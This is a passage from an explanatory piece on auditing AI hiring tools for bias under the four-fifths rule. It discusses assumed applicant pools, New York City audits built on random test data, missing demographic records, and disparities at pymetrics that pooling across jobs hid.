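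These results show convincingly that a fairness measure can point the wrong way when its labels come from biased decisions. The size of the hidden disparity is less certain because the corrected labels are also estimates, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how good any applicant really was. The last row of the table also favours their method, since the same procedure corrected both the training labels and the test labels. The models were only slightly better than chance at ranking applicants, scoring 0.58 to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

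The correction requires equally qualified groups, which the experiment guaranteed by design. An auditor who equalised hiring rates in an ordinary employer's records would be assuming that men and women, or Black and white people, had applied with equal qualifications. A résumé experiment also cannot supply the missing performance ratings, because its applicants are fictitious and cannot be hired.

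## The assumed applicant pool and the cutoff score

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing how anyone would have performed in the job. But the ratio depends on the model, on who applies and on how high the employer sets the cutoff, so an auditor who invents the applicant pool partly determines the result.

### One model, several ratios

Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread among male and female applicants, and the women average 0.3 standard deviations lower. Let *d* be this gap, and let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which the men's average exceeds the cutoff. The impact ratio for women is

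Φ(*z* − *d*) / Φ(*z*),

where Φ(*z*) is again the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations. If the model selects half of the men, *z* is 0 and the ratio is 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76. If the employer raises the cutoff until only a tenth of the men pass, *z* is −1.28 and the ratio is 0.057 / 0.10, or 0.57.

An auditor without applicant records might assume a gap of 0.2 instead. The ratios would then be 0.84 and 0.69, so at the lower cutoff the model would pass the four-fifths rule when it should fail.

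| Gap in average scores, standard deviations | Ratio if 80% of men pass | Ratio if 50% of men pass | Ratio if 10% of men pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The ratio drops below 0.8 at a gap of 0.48 if the model selects 80% of the men, 0.25 if it selects half, and 0.12 if it selects a tenth. Small errors in the assumed gap therefore matter most for employers who select few applicants.

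The assumed spread of scores also affects the ratio of women's pass rate to men's. If men and women have the same average score but the standard deviation of women's scores is 10% smaller, the ratio is 1 when half of the men pass and 0.77 when a tenth do.

New York's rule for scoring tools sets the cutoff at the median score, which depends on the mix of applicants. With a gap of 0.3, the ratio is 0.77 if women are a tenth of the pool and just over 0.80 if they are nine-tenths. An auditor who invents the pool also chooses the share of women in it.

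### Where assumed gaps come from

Personnel psychologists usually report group differences on selection tests as *d*, the gap in average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A meta-analysis combines many studies of these gaps, and its tables may list an average gap for each kind of test, such as reasoning tests, interviews or personality questionnaires. An auditor can build simulated records from these averages instead of guessing, but the result will depend on which table they use.

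Some studies measure applicants, and others measure employees whom an employer has already selected using their scores. Suppose female applicants average 0.3 standard deviations below male applicants on a test, and an employer hires everyone who scores above the male average. The men hired then average 0.80 standard deviations above the cutoff, and the women 0.70. The standard deviation among those hired is about 0.58 of the original, so the gap between male and female employees is 0.10 / 0.58, or about 0.17 of the employees' standard deviation. An auditor who applied that figure to new applicants would calculate ratios of 0.86 and 0.73 for the two cutoffs in the first example, when the true ratios are 0.76 and 0.57.

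Averaging over occupations can cause a similar error, because applicants for engineering jobs may differ from one another in different ways than applicants for sales assistant jobs do.

A selection model may also combine several features, while a table may list the group gap for each feature separately. Suppose a model averages two features that vary equally, and the groups differ by 0.6 standard deviations on one and not at all on the other. If the features are unrelated within each group, the gap in the model's score is 0.42 standard deviations. If their correlation is 0.5, the score varies more, so the gap is only 0.35. When half of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio is 0.67 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The auditor therefore has to assume the correlations as well as the gaps.

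In this example, the auditor at least runs the model. An auditor who assigns a gap directly to the model's scores can calculate the ratio from the formula without running the model, and so learns nothing about the model.

### Invented scores in New York's audits

Some auditors in New York have invented the scores. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find under the city's law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, where each audit covers one tool and one type of position. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the data type in the other 9%.

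In some of the audits with test data, the applicants' scores came from "random.uniform", a Python function that draws random numbers from a range, with every value equally likely. If an auditor uses the same range for every group, about half of each group will score above the median and the impact ratios will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people. Only chance can produce a low ratio. If a group of 17 people is compared with a group in which exactly half score above the median, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about one time in six.

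Another set of test data produced equal selection rates for every group. Those rates are correct for the invented records, but they may be weak evidence of the rates among real applicants. As with matched résumés, any tool that ignores sex and race will select invented groups at equal rates if the auditor gives them the same qualifications.

Gerchick and colleagues question whether results like these have any relationship to the tools' effects in practice. Readers of the audits may not realise that this relationship is in doubt. One audit that relied entirely on test data had a dashboard that coded results green, yellow or red, and every result was green.

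### Problems with real records

Historical data are also an imperfect benchmark. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several of them, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let *n* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *k* the number of them whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would be between

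*k* / (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose an employer knows that the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but has no record of the sex of another 40 applicants. If all 40 are women, the women's selection rate is between 32% and 61%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the ratio is between 0.64 and 1.21. If only half of the 40 are women, the range is 0.75 to 1.08. Like the ranges for joined files, these show which ratios are possible given the records, not which are likely.

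When Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to one group at a time, the lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They doubt that either assumption holds in practice, but even at 28%, missing data could change the result for many groups.

Over half of the audits (54%) included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the denominator is the rate for the most-selected group. Some auditors had apparently used a different group's rate. Several employers also published what seemed to be identical results for the same tools, probably because the rule lets auditors pool data from different employers. An employer can therefore rely on an audit whose data include few or none of its own applicants. Even when the data come from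 its own applicants, the ratio at the median score may differ greatly from the ratio at the employer's cutoff, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities at every point in the range of scores.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024) reports that the population breakdowns in some published audits suggest the data came from outside New York. The paper, by the founder and the lead data scientist of Eticas.ai, which sells audit software, calls for the law to require records from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. Until auditors can rule out such problems, a disagreement between a synthetic ratio and a historical one does not prove that the synthetic one is wrong.

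### Disparities that disappear when jobs are pooled

Pooling can hide a disparity even when every record is complete. Suppose a vendor's models screen applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

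Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the opposite gaps cancel and the pooled ratio is perfect.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what pooling hid at pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The company trains each client's model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from other players. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants.

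The researchers first pooled all the applications and then analysed each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
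| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled rate divided by white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The pooled ratios satisfy the four-fifths rule, and pymetrics's own researchers reported the same in 2023. Yet about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. If the models at those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed this stage. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

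Gaps in opposite directions probably explain little of the difference between the pooled and separate results, because 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and only four against white applicants. Pooling can also shrink a large gap by averaging it with smaller gaps in the same direction. If a vendor's models select 60% of white applicants for each of ten equally sized jobs, and 57% of Black applicants for nine of them but 30% for the tenth, the pooled ratio is 0.905, even though the tenth job's ratio is 0.50.

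US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same, and they point out that New York's worked example appears to merge data from several employers into one calculation.

Their results also show how much an assumed gap can depend on the occupation. The average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales positions but 0.65 in architecture and engineering, which had only eight positions. If the most-selected group passed at 58% in both fields, these ratios would correspond to gaps of about 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. The average for all positions was 0.84, so an auditor who used it to simulate engineering applicants would have expected the engineering positions to pass the four-fifths rule.

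These data have gaps too, since only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low, because the counts exclude positions where too few applicants stated their race. The researchers also cannot tell whether the disparities were unlawful or whether the models selected good workers.

### The earlier audit of pymetrics

An outside audit of the same vendor had been much more reassuring. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit, in which a team from Northeastern University examined pymetrics's software in summer 2020. The company funded the work through a grant to the university, and four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, although the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

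Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a pool of typically over 10,000 past players who stated their sex and race. The records are real, but the pool is artificial because the company selects players to give each group an equal share. A model may go into use only if its impact ratios are at least 0.8 with the cutoff at both the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores.

The auditors confirmed that the software calculated the ratios correctly and did not use sex or race as inputs to the models. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the employee data pymetrics would use for training. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

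This does not contradict the later findings, because Wilson and colleagues tested whether the company carried out its own check correctly, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to applicants. Wilson and colleagues had warned that they could not directly audit whether the test pool was representative. The pool included only people who had applied for jobs at pymetrics's earlier clients and had volunteered their sex and race. The audit also did not cover customised models or combinations of sex and race. In the later data, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

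A likely reason why models that passed beforehand failed in use is that the applicants for each position differed from the test pool. A difference in cutoffs is less likely, because the models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and ratios are usually higher when more people pass. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

A generic synthetic pool would probably have missed some of these disparities too, though neither study ran one through the company's models. If an auditor simulated 10,000 players with one set of group differences and ran them through every model, separate results for each model would show which ones rely heavily on games where the simulated groups differ. But the pool would contain the same people for every position, so it would miss a disparity that arises because a particular job attracts, for instance, experienced white applicants and less experienced Black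 ones. Combining the results for all the models would hide even more disparities.

The auditor would also miss repeated rejection if every simulated application came from a new person. Among real people who applied to four pymetrics-screened positions, 10% were rejected by all four. If each position had rejected a random 42% of its applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. But Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess over chance in an experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies.

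### Synthetic pools that only look diverse

Giving every group an equal share of the records can make a test seem more thorough than it is. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this "diversity-washing", meaning that synthetic data only superficially answer criticism of who is represented in a dataset. They noticed the risk while using synthetic faces to evaluate a face-recognition system. They argue that diversity in real faces often comes from cultural practices that are hard to quantify.

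Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 simulated applicants for every combination of sex and race but draws all their careers from one distribution. The pool looks balanced, and each group's selection rate has a margin of error of only about three percentage points. That margin covers chance variation in drawing the records, but not the possibility that Native American women's real careers differ from the assumed ones.

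### What invented pools are good for

An auditor can use an invented applicant pool to find faults in a new tool before it rejects anyone. The auditor can also create conditions that real records might not contain, as Wilson and colleagues did when they manipulated pymetrics's training data to test the company's safeguards.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the handling of missing data affected the results. Some players skip games or leave them unfinished, and pymetrics fills the gaps with the median value for all players. The amount of missing data differed between some groups, so filling gaps this way could have treated groups unequally. The researchers filled the gaps in the test pool by several other methods and recalculated the impact ratios. The choice of method made little difference at cutoffs below the 90th percentile, and the model passed the four-fifths rule at cutoffs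 up to the 80th.

Invented pools also let auditors test how a model treats rare groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object to the city's exemption for groups under 2% of the data. They cite census figures showing that Native American and Alaska Native women make up 0.11% of New York's population, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women 0.02%. A pool of 10,000 that matched the city would contain about 11 women from the first group and two from the second. An auditor could instead create 1,000 records for each group and vary one detail at a time, such as a degree from a tribal college. This would show how the model responds to such a degree, but not how many real applicants have one.

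An auditor who is unsure of the gap between groups can test many pools instead of choosing one. In the example with normal scores, suppose half of the men pass and experts agree that the gap is between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. The ratio is then between 0.62 and 0.76, so the model fails at every gap in that range. If the experts agree only that the gap is between 0.1 and 0.3, the ratio is between 0.76 and 0.92, and the auditor should report that the result is uncertain. An auditor with access to the model can do the same with applicants' features instead of their scores, which also tests how the model combines those features.

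An assumed applicant pool can combine real people with simulated applications. Bommasani and colleagues took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics score them with models for positions they had never applied to, which produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person would have been recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated people applying more widely, but only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. A person would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. The researchers could not have estimated this from records of actual applications, because nobody had applied to all of those positions.

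Once a tool is in use, an auditor can compare the first real applicants with the invented pools and discard any pools that are unrealistic. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics says it keeps testing its models on real applicants after release and replaces any model that fails. Their audit did not cover that process.
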